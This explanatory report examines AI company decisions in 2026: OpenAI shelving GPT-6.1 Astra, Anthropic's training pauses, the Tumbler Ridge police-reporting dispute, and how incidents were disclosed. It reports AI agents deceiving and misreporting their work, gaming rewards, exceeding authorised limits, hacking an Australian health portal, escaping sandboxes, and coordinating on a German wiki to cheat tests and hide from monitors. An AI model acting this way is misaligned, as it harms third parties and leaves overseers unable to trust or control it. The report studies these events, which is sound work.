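The clearest case of safety advice stopping a release came during the September pause. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

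The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not identify them.

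The model also had the advantage of being less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two findings may be related, because a model that pushes past obstacles gets more work done, but some obstacles are limits it should respect. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

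As with the 2025 update, OpenAI had to weigh a more useful product against a flaw in its behaviour, but this time it had measured the flaw. Before releasing the first Astra model, OpenAI had tested how reliably the model stayed within its authorised scope and had called it its most aligned model to date. Compared with that baseline, the new version looked worse to the researchers. The decision also fits the 2025 promise to block launches over deception. But OpenAI has not published the scores or the "bar", so outsiders can't tell whether it set the standard before or after seeing the results.

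The New York Times story in DT Next attributes the decision to researchers' concerns, which is better evidence of staff influence on leadership than exists for either pause. But no published account identifies who made the final decision or anyone who wanted to release the model. Jain, an executive, explained the decision publicly but may not have made it.

OpenAI cancelled the release the day before its annual developer conference, which must have been awkward. But it already had more demand for the first Astra model than it could comfortably serve. Earlier in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to preserve computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Holding back the next model would therefore lose it fewer sales. OpenAI could also recover some of its investment, since it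 planned to keep refining the underlying model for later versions.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic checked its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three cases because a testing partner's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the access. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests.

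Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal cyber evaluations too. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with scoring rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the evaluations and most of the training were running again by August 31. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or an updated system for detecting escape attempts.

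Anthropic has not described any internal argument over these pauses or said who ordered them. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development, so leaders and employees probably agreed in general terms.

Anthropic's less publicised decisions from earlier in the year are more informative, because nothing had yet gone wrong in public. In February, staff saw signs that a model called Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards. It addressed notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added many disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

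In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Its security team also led a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary. Based on a forecast, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its normal work.

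Warnings also failed at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged some training environments as flawed but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms. As a result, the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. To find out how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A model trained on so many flawed tasks is an extreme case, but the result suggests that the dismissed warnings were about a real danger.

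Better tests before release might not have prevented the summer's incidents. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without exceeding its permitted limits.

### What separates the two groups

| Decision | Recent public incident | Test set in advance | Delay | Known disagreement |
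|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o, 2024 | No | Yes | None | Employees complained about the schedule |
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o update, 2025 | No | None for sycophancy | None | Experts' doubts against user data |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Yes | In part, the Critical threshold | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | None published |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | Yes | In part, the alert rule | 11 days | None published |
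| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Indefinite | Researchers raised concerns, no known opponent |
| Anthropic pauses tests and training, summer 2026 | Yes | No | Several weeks for some training | None published |

The company had another model to sell in every case, so that doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. In 2025 OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o within days, and in 2024 it had a tested version ready. Unmet demand for the existing model may matter more, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, but similar information about the other cases is lacking.

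The size of the delay doesn't explain which objections succeeded either. Holding back the 2025 update would have been one of the smallest delays on the list, but the developer released it despite the objection. The objection to GPT-6.1 Astra succeeded even though it meant shelving the model with no end date.

Setting a test in advance seems to help safety staff obtain a delay when the model fails it. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to delay Astra could cite the Critical threshold as a written standard. The GPT-4o launch also had a formal test, but managers kept to the launch date by allowing less time for the test. Anthropic paused its summer training even though no test required it to.

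A recent public incident is the only factor that matches the outcome in all six cases, and it could plausibly affect the decision. After a widely reported break-in, the product manager in the earlier hypothetical might raise her estimate of the loss from $5 million to $25 million, which would lower her threshold for pausing from 20% to 4%. At a 14% risk, she would then agree with the lawyer, and the company would pause without a dispute. This could explain why there is so little evidence of disputes over the 2026 pauses.

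The match could still be a coincidence. If a factor is unrelated to the outcome but present in four of the six cases, the chance that those are exactly the four cautious decisions is 1 in 15, or about 7%. With four such independent factors, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 24%. The cases also aren't really separate, since three of the four cautious decisions came from one company within about two months, and all four followed the same summer of incidents.

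The year could also explain the outcomes, because both launches that went ahead were in 2024 or 2025, and all four cautious decisions were in 2026, when models were more capable and governments were paying closer attention. The employees' emails about monitoring weaken this explanation a little, because executives at the same company apparently set that warning aside only months before the breach. Anthropic's actions in February and April strengthen it, because they show that a company can slow down before it has a public incident.

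The six cases also became public in different ways. Employees leaked the dispute over GPT-4o, and OpenAI explained the sycophantic update after millions of people had seen it. The companies announced most of their own pauses, at a time when they wanted to look careful. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. Companies may have overruled safety objections after July 2026 that have not leaked yet. One well-documented example of an overruled objection would be a better test of the public-incident explanation than several more pauses.

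## Why did OpenAI not report the Tumbler Ridge user to the police?

OpenAI says it did not report Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user who wrote about gun violence, because her messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Some of the employees who reviewed her account in June 2025 disagreed and wanted to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned her. In February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

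In the disputes over releases and training runs, much of the harm from a false alarm fell on the company. In decisions about reporting users to the police, both kinds of mistake mainly hurt outsiders. An unnecessary report could bring the police to the home of a harmless teenager, and a failure to report could lead to deaths.

### From the flag to the apology

Van Rootselaar described violent scenarios to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior managers to call the police.

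The magazine Mother Jones later reported that OpenAI had banned the account over a discussion of attacking a famous, real shopping mall, and that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account on which ChatGPT advised her how to avoid another flag. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* repeats both findings. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting.

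On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. The Journal then reported on the internal debate, and that month the Canadian government demanded safety changes from the company.

Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman the same month, and another 30 people who had been at the school sued on September 2. The province and the local school district filed their own suit later in September.

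### What the two sides disagreed about

British Columbia alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended reporting the user to the police, but that OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for threats that were both credible and imminent (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). If this is accurate, the reviewers and leaders may have interpreted the messages similarly but disagreed about whether a threat also had to be imminent, which more discussion of the evidence would not have settled.

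OpenAI chose this threshold itself. Its privacy policy for users outside the United States and the EU allowed, but did not require, it to give personal data to authorities to protect the public. The company also had Van Rootselaar's name, email address and approximate location.

It is sensible to ask whether a threat is imminent, because many violent fantasies come to nothing and a company that waits may learn which ones are serious. But once OpenAI had banned the account, its staff could no longer see whether her plans were becoming more definite. The shooting came eight months later, so the judgement that violence was not imminent may even have been correct. A company that bans people who seem dangerous, but reports only those who seem about to act, has no good way to notice when someone it has banned is about to act.

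OpenAI staff were having the same argument over other users. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises a second Wall Street Journal report, which AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) dates to May 2, 2026. Citing people familiar with the matter, the Journal described a meeting in summer 2025 at which investigators, lawyers, and operations and product policy staff reviewed about ten cases to decide what OpenAI should report. Mint's summary does not make clear whether Van Rootselaar's case was among them.

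The investigators wanted far more reports than the roughly 15 to 30 that OpenAI typically made each year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views that Altman had expressed inside the company. OpenAI has also argued that over-reporting is harmful, for example when officers turn up unannounced and distress a young person and their family.

Lawyers worried about liability could have argued for or against reporting. Reporting a harmless user might lead to a privacy complaint, while not reporting Van Rootselaar led to 41 lawsuits. Every report a company makes carries the risk of a privacy complaint, but lawsuits over a failure to report were probably much harder to foresee in the summer of 2025.

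The meeting also covered a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting and whom OpenAI had reported. Employees also debated whether to report a teenager in Texas who had role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and as far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone. From what is public, his messages look at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, so someone who could have reported only one of the two might well have chosen him.

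### Who made the decision?

Most accounts have leaders rejecting the reviewers' advice, but at least one has the reviewers deciding for themselves.

| Account | Who wanted a report | Who decided against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, relaying the Journal's first report | Some of about a dozen employees | Management |
| Fortune, also relaying the Journal | Not specified | The dozen employees, after a debate |
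| Mint, relaying the Journal's May report | Employees who reviewed the messages | OpenAI's leaders |
| Plaintiffs in September 2026 | The Intelligence and Investigations team | The global affairs team, with Altman's approval |
| Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer | Not specified | Not specified, but he says Chris Lehane had no part in it |

Fortune (2026) writes that staff debated making a report and "ultimately decided not to", but it may have left out their managers' role when shortening the Journal's story. The Next Web (2026) also attributes the decision to the leadership. The account that the leadership decided has more support, but less than the number of articles suggests, because most of them rely on one newspaper.

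In April, the families suing OpenAI alleged that it had kept quiet to protect its reputation and a coming stock market listing, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). The September plaintiffs also alleged that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Lehane, had overruled the investigators. One of them, a teacher named Deidre Rushlow, alleged that Lehane, who is not a defendant, or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. She made this allegation "on information and belief", which means she believes it but doesn't know it first-hand.

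Kwon told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that political or public relations concerns played a part. The investigators and the legal department, the two sides in the argument about referrals, both report to Kwon, at least now. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended contacting the police.

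OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't help in working out who was responsible, because it doesn't cover individual users who might be dangerous.

### Why it is hard to pick out the real threats

Violence is rare enough that even an accurate warning system mostly flags harmless people. In a hypothetical example, a company handles 1 million conversations, each with a different person, and 10 of them precede violence. An automated flag catches 8 of those 10, along with 0.1% of the rest, which is about 1,000 harmless people. A flagged person therefore has less than a 1% chance of being a real threat.

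Now suppose human reviewers read everything the system flagged. They recognise 6 of the 8 real threats and clear 95% of the innocent people. A manager then applies a stricter test and reports only the people who seem about to act.

| Stage | Real threats | Innocent people | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the automated flag | 8 | about 1,000 | 0.8% |
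| After human review | 6 | 50 | 11% |
| After the stricter test | 3 | 5 | 38% |

Human review spares 950 innocent people a police report and makes each remaining case about 13 times as likely to be real. The reviewers would still be wrong about eight people for every one they were right about. The stricter test spares 45 more innocent people but misses 3 more attackers, so the company reports only 3 of the original 10.

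More care at the later stages can't catch the two attackers the software failed to flag. Reviewers also add little if they read the same words as the software and make the same mistakes. They do better when they can see a pattern across many conversations, but they still can't tell whether the user owns a gun or has frightened the neighbours.

The police sometimes know things about a user that the company doesn't. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that officers in British Columbia had been called to Van Rootselaar's home after she started a fire while on drugs. A report from OpenAI would have let an officer consider her messages together with the fire. It might not have prevented the attack, but the officer could have made a better-informed guess about the danger.

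This is a good argument for treating a police report as one more stage of review. But the company can't control what the police do next. An officer might check a database and call a school counsellor, or might arrive at the user's door at night.

Whether an 11% chance is high enough to justify a report depends on how much harm a mistaken report does and how often a report prevents an attack. If the police prevented half the attacks they heard about, reporting all 56 people would stop three attacks and bother 50 innocent people. Many would accept that when an attack can kill eight. Reporting everyone the software flagged would stop one more attack but bother 950 more innocent people. It would also make the serious cases harder to find among the weak ones, and users who expected a report might stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one that nobody monitors.

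In June 2025, Van Rootselaar was like one of the 56 people left after human review, most of whom would never hurt anyone. The employees who wanted to report her turned out to be right. But outsiders can't judge those employees fairly without knowing about their other cases, and the same is true of the on-call staff who let ExploitGym continue.

### How OpenAI's rules have changed

After the shooting, OpenAI promised to improve its police referrals and its detection of banned users who come back. According to Mint, the company says it would report Van Rootselaar's account if it came up today.

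OpenAI's published test for notifying the police still requires the risk to be imminent. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reported that, under its earlier policy, OpenAI might tell the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, the company wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

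OpenAI has changed how much evidence staff need to report a user. It now describes its criteria as "flexible", because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, the means and the timing of an attack. Staff investigate the more serious cases in depth against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. This should make it easier for a worried reviewer to get a report through. But flexible criteria also leave more to the judgement of whoever makes the final decision, and OpenAI doesn't say in the post who that is.

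The number of reports seems to have risen sharply. OpenAI announced on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, more than 25 times the 15 to 30 that the Journal's sources described. The comparison is rough, because the old figure comes from unnamed people and the new one from the company, and they may not count the same things. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it also gave no breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the referrals concerned real threats.

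OpenAI is also adding steps short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such conversations. It plans to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. A message to a parent is less drastic than a police visit, so the company can justify it at a lower probability of harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls only in autumn 2025, after it had banned Van Rootselaar, and they depend on a parent linking the accounts.

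OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report would be more useful if it included how many cases staff reviewed and how often reviewers and managers disagreed.

### The lawsuits

By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, all before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court for Northern California. The plaintiffs allege negligence, among other things. British Columbia wants changes to ChatGPT and money for emergency costs and a new school. Eby said the September suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

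OpenAI argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it asked Judge Corley to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company contends that the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff had relied on a California duty to protect third parties, which OpenAI says applies to licensed psychotherapists and not to itself or ChatGPT.

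OpenAI also pointed out that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This matters because even an officer who had read them all would not have known where to go. OpenAI added that the user's daily average fell from about 30 messages to about three from November 2025. That is less relevant to the June decision because it happened months later.

On December 3 Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, with narrow redactions for material such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court set December 8 for the release and December 17 for a hearing on whether the cases should move to British Columbia.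 The conversations may show how clear the warning was in June 2025, but the plaintiffs would need OpenAI's internal messages to learn who decided not to pass it on.

Corley had not ruled by early December on whether OpenAI had a duty to report. Much of the case against OpenAI depends on its employees having read the messages, so if courts find such a duty, another company might conclude that it is safer not to review users' messages.

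### Canada's bill

A law requiring companies to look would avoid that problem. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who profit from them. He argued for an independent authority.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require protocols for crises that involve self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an advocacy group for AI safety in Canada, said the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out. For a case like this one, the important detail is when a company would have to call the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what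 the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

The main objection to the bill resembles the one OpenAI's lawyers made to wider reporting. In *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech*, Dehaas argues that companies facing enormous fines will remove borderline posts, including lawful ones. He is writing about deleted posts, but a fine for failing to report dangerous users would also give companies an incentive to report harmless ones. The Department of Justice Canada's review of the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights it could affect.

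The bill was still before a committee of the House of Commons on November 19, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026), and it must pass the House and the Senate to become law. Until then, the company still largely decides for itself whether to call the Canadian police about a user.

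## How do internal divisions affect what a company discloses about its own incidents?

When an AI company's model causes an incident, the company may know about it long before the victim does. The department that takes charge has a lot of influence over who else finds out, and when. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and announced it a day after telling the victim. It treated its agents' takeover of a German wiki as a research matter and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Staff approached an agent's break-in at an Australian government website as a technical problem, and Australia heard about it 12 weeks later.

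### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the company's public models was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it hacked into the portal and took both public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23.

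Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the break-in when it happened. The security team found it while reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach, and had documented it by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10, to say that a model had found a way to make the server run commands without a password, but that OpenAI had no evidence of the model seeing patients' records.

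The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived, began checking the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived and 92 days after the break-in. The first 54 of those days passed before the earliest known record at OpenAI, and OpenAI then knew for 29 days before the Australian government received the email.

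Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

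Services Australia's security staff, a little like OpenAI's, wanted to confirm that the problem was real before they raised a general alarm, although their security chief did warn other technology executives early. Checking first is normal in security work, so OpenAI's delay isn't by itself a sign that it wanted to hide something.

### Did anyone want to tell Australia sooner?

A company can disclose an incident late because the people who knew about it didn't pass the information on, because someone argued for telling the victim and lost, or because everyone who knew agreed to wait.

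Kwon gave two reasons for the delay when he testified to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said OpenAI had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to the affected parties. He also said people had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both explanations describe people who agreed. He added that the company should probably have been talking to more people about how to disclose such incidents well, which suggests that few people were involved.

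Kwon had a stake in this account, and he may not have known all the details. When an Australian MP asked him whether staff had used AI to write the email, he said he didn't think so but would check. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* relays a later Guardian Australia report that the legal and security teams had written parts of the email with AI, and that people had checked the final version. If so, OpenAI's lawyers, and not just its security team, knew about the breach before the email went out.

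It is less clear whether it reached the people who deal with governments. On August 10, the American congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI how often its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. OpenAI replied on August 31, but Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that the company had left this and several other questions unanswered. On September 1, Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and according to Antena 3 the breach did not come up.

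By both dates the security team had a written record of the Medicare break-in. Either that information had not reached Altman and the people who answered Casar, or they knew and did not tell officials who would obviously have wanted to hear about it. There is no public proof either way.

The record best fits a small group deciding together to wait, possibly without telling the rest of the company. It contains no evidence that anyone at OpenAI argued for telling Australia sooner, but the tabled documents are the Australian government's own files, which would be unlikely to show an argument inside OpenAI.

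OpenAI apologised publicly before the hearing, and Kwon apologised again during it. He said the company would now notify affected parties even when it doesn't fully understand what has happened. He also said it had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, because new alarms go off when a model in training misuses the internet. The improvement is therefore partly due to faster detection and partly to a greater willingness to tell people.

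### What each unit wants from timing

Security staff usually want to finish investigating before they tell anyone. Early findings are often wrong, and a company that announces a small breach and later has to admit a large one looks careless or dishonest. They also prefer to keep a flaw private until it is fixed.

OpenAI's policy for reporting flaws in other companies' software follows this logic. As OpenAI describes it, staff validate each finding, have a security engineer review the report, and send it privately, preferably to the vendor's security address. The Medicare email looked much like such a report, although nobody has confirmed that staff were following the policy. The process makes sense for a researcher who has only found a weakness, but OpenAI's agent had already used the weakness to take data. The agency needed to know about the break-in as well as the flaw.

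To limit liability, a company's lawyers may advise against disclosing an incident when the law is vague, because disclosure could be an early admission, but insist on reporting it promptly when the law sets a clear deadline.

Policy staff don't want a government to learn about an incident from the press, so they generally want to tell officials early and the public later. The Australian documents show why, since government staffers worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Telling officials first can put policy staff in conflict with colleagues who want to publish quickly.

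Safety researchers have the strongest reason to share lessons from an incident early, because another developer's models may be about to behave the same way. They may only need to describe how the model behaved, without naming the victim or describing the flaw. But they also tend to prefer thorough papers, which take months.

The length of the delay can depend on whose losses an adviser counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowing all the facts about a breach is worth $1 million to the company because it avoids corrections and false alarms. Each week of investigation supplies half of the facts still missing, so the first week is worth $500,000, the second $250,000, and so on. Meanwhile, the victim's server has an open flaw. Each week there is a 3% chance that someone else will use it and do $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $300,000 per week.

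An adviser who counts the whole loss of $300,000 a week would tell the victim after one week, because a second week of investigation is worth less than that. An adviser who expects the company to pay only a tenth of the damage, and counts only that $30,000 a week, would wait five weeks, because even the fifth week of investigation is worth slightly more. The advisers agree about the facts and the risk, but the victim finds out four weeks later if the company follows the second adviser's recommendation.

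The company could send a short warning on the first day and keep investigating, if it accepted that it might have to correct itself. The calculation leaves out this option because it assumes that the company must choose between investigating and telling. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to send early warnings while still investigating, although its handling of Hugging Face in July had already shown that this was possible.

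### The 2023 intrusion

In early 2023, a hacker got into a chat forum used by OpenAI employees, according to Cyber Daily's *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (2024), which relays a New York Times story based on two anonymous sources. OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board but not the FBI, and reasoned that the hacker had not breached the systems that host the company's AI. The article adds that an employee warned that future incidents could seriously affect national security.

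The executives judged the incident by what this hacker had reached, while the employee worried about what a future hacker might reach. More information about the intrusion would not have settled that disagreement. The board also knew about the intrusion, so a failure to pass on the news can't explain why OpenAI did not call the authorities. This case is better evidence of a difference in judgement than anything in the Medicare case. It isn't clear, though, that the employee specifically asked the company to inform the authorities.

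Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher at OpenAI, also sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop Chinese and other state-backed hackers from stealing its technology. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, ostensibly for leaking internal information, but he believes the dismissal was politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said that his concerns had not led to his departure and that the company had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. He therefore could not have taken part in the decision to keep the intrusion private, but his memo is evidence of a wider dispute about security.

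### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German wiki about programming that anyone can edit. For roughly two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used it to swap tips on cheating in tests, hacking, and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Nightingale, a group of independent researchers, worked out that OpenAI's agents had been using the site. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

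Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known too, and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. Neither statement addresses the claim about executives.

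If the employees are right, the disagreement was over whether to disclose the incident, and executives resisted those who were willing to disclose it. The evidence is stronger than in the Medicare case, where no employee has made such a claim. But it rests on anonymous accounts, and it isn't clear which units the employees worked in or what reasons the executives gave them.

OpenAI explained its silence differently. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as writing that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question". It normally put such findings in research publications and system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and it saw the wiki as more of the behaviour it had already described there. But the Hugging Face incident involved a security breach at two companies, so it went through the usual procedure for security incidents.

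This is understandable from a researcher's point of view, since the agents had filled an almost abandoned website with notes and a paper could describe the pattern later. But the volunteers deleting those notes would probably have wanted to hear from OpenAI sooner. A research team also has no particular reason to ask who outside the company needs to know. A security team asks this routinely, though it sometimes takes a month to act on the answer.

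How a company classifies an incident can determine when it becomes public, even if nobody openly argues for secrecy. Classification is also a convenient explanation for the timing, since an executive who wanted to avoid a second scandal while handling the first would have found it very useful to label the incident as research.

### OpenAI's disclosure process of September 2026

On September 16, OpenAI announced a process for reporting incidents of this kind in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and less frequent than they should have been, because it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. It now intends to publish cases even before fixing the behaviour.

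Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further. Investigators work out what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the framework's three tracks.

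| Track | For | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Cases that need little further work | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Cases that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those that may require telling a third party | None fixed |

OpenAI released six incident reports on the same day, and they show how slowly it had been disclosing incidents. Staff had discovered at least two of the six incidents on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and the public learned of them 114 days later. In one, a model used a password-like key that someone had left exposed online, failed to find the earnings figures it was looking for and made them up. Under a 12-business-day limit, that report would have been due around June 10.

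Earlier publication might also have helped OpenAI's own staff. Asianet Newsable notes that another of the six reports described models using the Artifactory server as a message board, apparently the same board a team had noticed in late May. If the team had flagged it and the reviewers had chosen one of the faster tracks, OpenAI would have published an account by about mid-June. The on-call staff who came across the board on June 27 could then have read about it on the company's website.

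The slow track is the weakest part of the process because it has no deadline and is meant for the cases most likely to involve outsiders. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The company announced that breach within about two days of tracing it, so the new process would have allowed more delay than the old improvised response.

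A company can be justified in delaying publication if it might lead attackers to an unrepaired flaw, but this doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim, who has to do the repairs. The deadline for private notification could therefore be short even if the deadline for publication were long.

People inside the company can now also argue about which track a case belongs on. A lawyer who dislikes a report can delay it without having it rejected by persuading the reviewers that the case is complex. OpenAI may issue a preliminary notice before an investigation ends but hold back the full details over legal, security or responsible-disclosure concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. OpenAI could make such delays easier to detect by publishing how many cases it sends to each track and how long the slow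 ones take.

OpenAI's six incident reports did not include the Medicare breach. The company had emailed Services Australia about it only days before, and the prime minister's office still had not heard. OpenAI warned that the reports were an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of its incidents, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Waiting for Australia to repair its server before going public was sensible. Still, readers who took the six reports as a fair picture of what OpenAI knew that day would have been badly mistaken.

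### What the law requires

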